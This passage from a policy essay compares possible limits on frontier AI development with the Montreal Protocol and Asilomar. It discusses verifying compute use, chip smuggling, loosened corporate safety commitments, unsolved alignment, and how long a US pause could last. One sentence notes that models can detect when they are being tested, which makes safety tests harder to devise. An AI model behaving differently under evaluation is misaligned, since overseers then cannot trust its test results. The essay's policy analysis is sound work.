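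- Slow the connections between groups of chips. A large training run needs them to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions does not.
- Ask the owner to declare what the chips computed, then repeat a sample elsewhere and compare the results.
- Build reporting into the chips themselves, although a government that owns the chips may find ways to tamper with them.

This research is at an early stage. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites, which would weaken the first method. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 because the gas spread around the world. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to look for buildings and power lines.

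The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but some get through. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies also buy chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or rent computing power remotely. Senators wanted to know how many chips had been diverted, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) discusses the questions the hearing left unanswered. Smuggling weakens the restrictions but doesn't make them useless, since China would hardly need smugglers if it could easily make enough of these chips itself.

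A larger difference from the Montreal Protocol is that the United States has not offered to lift its export controls if China slows its AI development, whereas a country outside the Protocol could escape the import bans by complying with the treaty's limits. The controls may widen the American lead, but for now they give China no reason to hold back. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could still make a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, provided each was confident that the other was constrained too.

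If persuasion failed, the MIRI treaty would go much further than refusing trade. MIRI's summary of the agreement (2026) lists sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. A country that destroyed a nuclear-armed rival's data centre would seriously risk war, so the threat of such attacks is credible only against weaker states.

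The American government has more power over companies at home. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the government effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. Those steps applied to release, not training, but they show that officials can hold back a large developer. The means of pressure are therefore stronger than they ever were for carbon dioxide, but there is no common limit to enforce.

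### Who may revise the rules

Companies have both tightened and loosened their safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI added monitoring after the incidents of 2026. But in April 2025 OpenAI had written into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead.

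NIH loosened its rules after most of the evidence had become reassuring, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise while the evidence on AI was becoming more worrying. Frontier AI meets the condition insofar as its rules can change, perhaps too easily. The companies lack a procedure that lets outsiders see the evidence and keeps one participant from rewriting the rule when it becomes inconvenient. NIH acquired such a procedure in 1978, and the ozone treaty had one from the start.

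Any common limit would also need frequent review. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects that a standard agreed today will need revisiting within a year or two, whereas the Montreal Protocol allows up to four years between assessments. Pachocki's proposal already provides for a series of limits, each tied to progress in monitoring.

### Asilomar and Montreal in the AI debate

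People who want to restrict AI cite the earlier cases mainly to show that restriction is possible. Scher cites the Montreal Protocol alongside arms control treaties to answer the claim that regulating AI development is unthinkable, but warns against concluding that it would be easy. He points out that AI is more profitable than CFCs were and that not everyone yet sees it as dangerous. He also sees one difference that favours restriction. A country that stayed outside the ozone treaty could profit from CFCs, but a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would be among the victims. That removes the reward for staying out, though only for governments that believe the danger is real.

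The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general convention followed by protocols on specific dangers. The ozone agreements took the same form, which does not depend on their particular history. Governments moved from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years this way, but a general convention commits them to very little, so they can also stop after that first step.

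In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, the journalist Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow those scientists, and describes the AI race as a collective action problem in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Molecular biologists in 1974 were also racing one another, and they solved the problem for seven months with a published request. But they were competing to make discoveries first, and a biologist who waited lost a few months' work, whereas an AI company that waits could lose its investors.

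Sceptics can cite Berg, who doubted that Asilomar's approach would work for technologies with economic interests behind them from the start. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals only after the ozone hole was discovered, which gives this view some support. The summer's AI incidents led to pauses and a voluntary accord, but were apparently not a large enough crisis to produce a treaty.

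### Whether anyone knows the remedy

At Asilomar in 1975 and Montreal in 1987, people were unsure of the hazard but had a good idea of what to do about it. Not building superhuman AI would be an equally certain remedy, but most developers and governments want to build it eventually, and nobody knows how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues and the AI Security Institute both regard alignment as unsolved.

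Biologists had a design for adequate containment within a year of starting their moratorium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium on superintelligence might last for decades if it continued until alignment was solved. People will accept a pause more readily if they can see an end to it.

One reply is that nobody had a full set of CFC substitutes in 1987 either. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol anyway, and the prospect of regulation then attracted the money needed to finish developing them. By analogy, a limit that developers could pass only by meeting a safety standard would give them a commercial reason to solve alignment. Pachocki's milestone works this way, and so did the Asilomar rule against cloning a whole tumour virus in bacteria until a safer host existed.

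People can adopt a restriction before a remedy is ready, as the reply says. But in 1987 DuPont already had promising candidates, and chemists could judge a substitute by measuring whether it contained chlorine and how long it lasted in the air. AI researchers have candidate methods but no test that would show a superhuman system to be safe, and such a test is harder to devise when models can detect that they are being tested. Investment can speed up a search when people can recognise success, but it is less dependable when developers under commercial pressure might persuade themselves that they have succeeded.

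How much this matters depends on what kind of problem alignment is, which is disputed. Amodei holds that people can make the risk very small by building AI in the right way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a theory of operational excellence and thinks it holds for today's systems but not for superintelligence. If Amodei is right, safety resembles laboratory containment and mostly requires time and discipline, whereas Mowshowitz's view implies that developers need a discovery whose timing nobody can plan.

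### How much time one country can buy

Lifland's main objection to Amodei follows from the second view. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If the slowdown must last five years and the lead is six months, the United States could slow down alone for only a tenth of that time before a Chinese developer caught up. Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

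The objection assumes that the required time is long. If another six months of work on monitoring would prevent a disaster, a domestic slowdown could provide those six months. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including three bills in Congress that would tighten chip controls. Tighter controls might lengthen the American lead, though hardly to many years.

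The aerosol bans of 1978 worked better without other countries' cooperation than a national AI pause would. Every tonne of CFC that Americans did not spray stayed out of the stratosphere, whatever Europe and Japan did. An American AI pause would delay the danger without reducing it if a Chinese company then built the same system. Its value would depend on how people used the extra months, and Lifland would use them for diplomacy. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.
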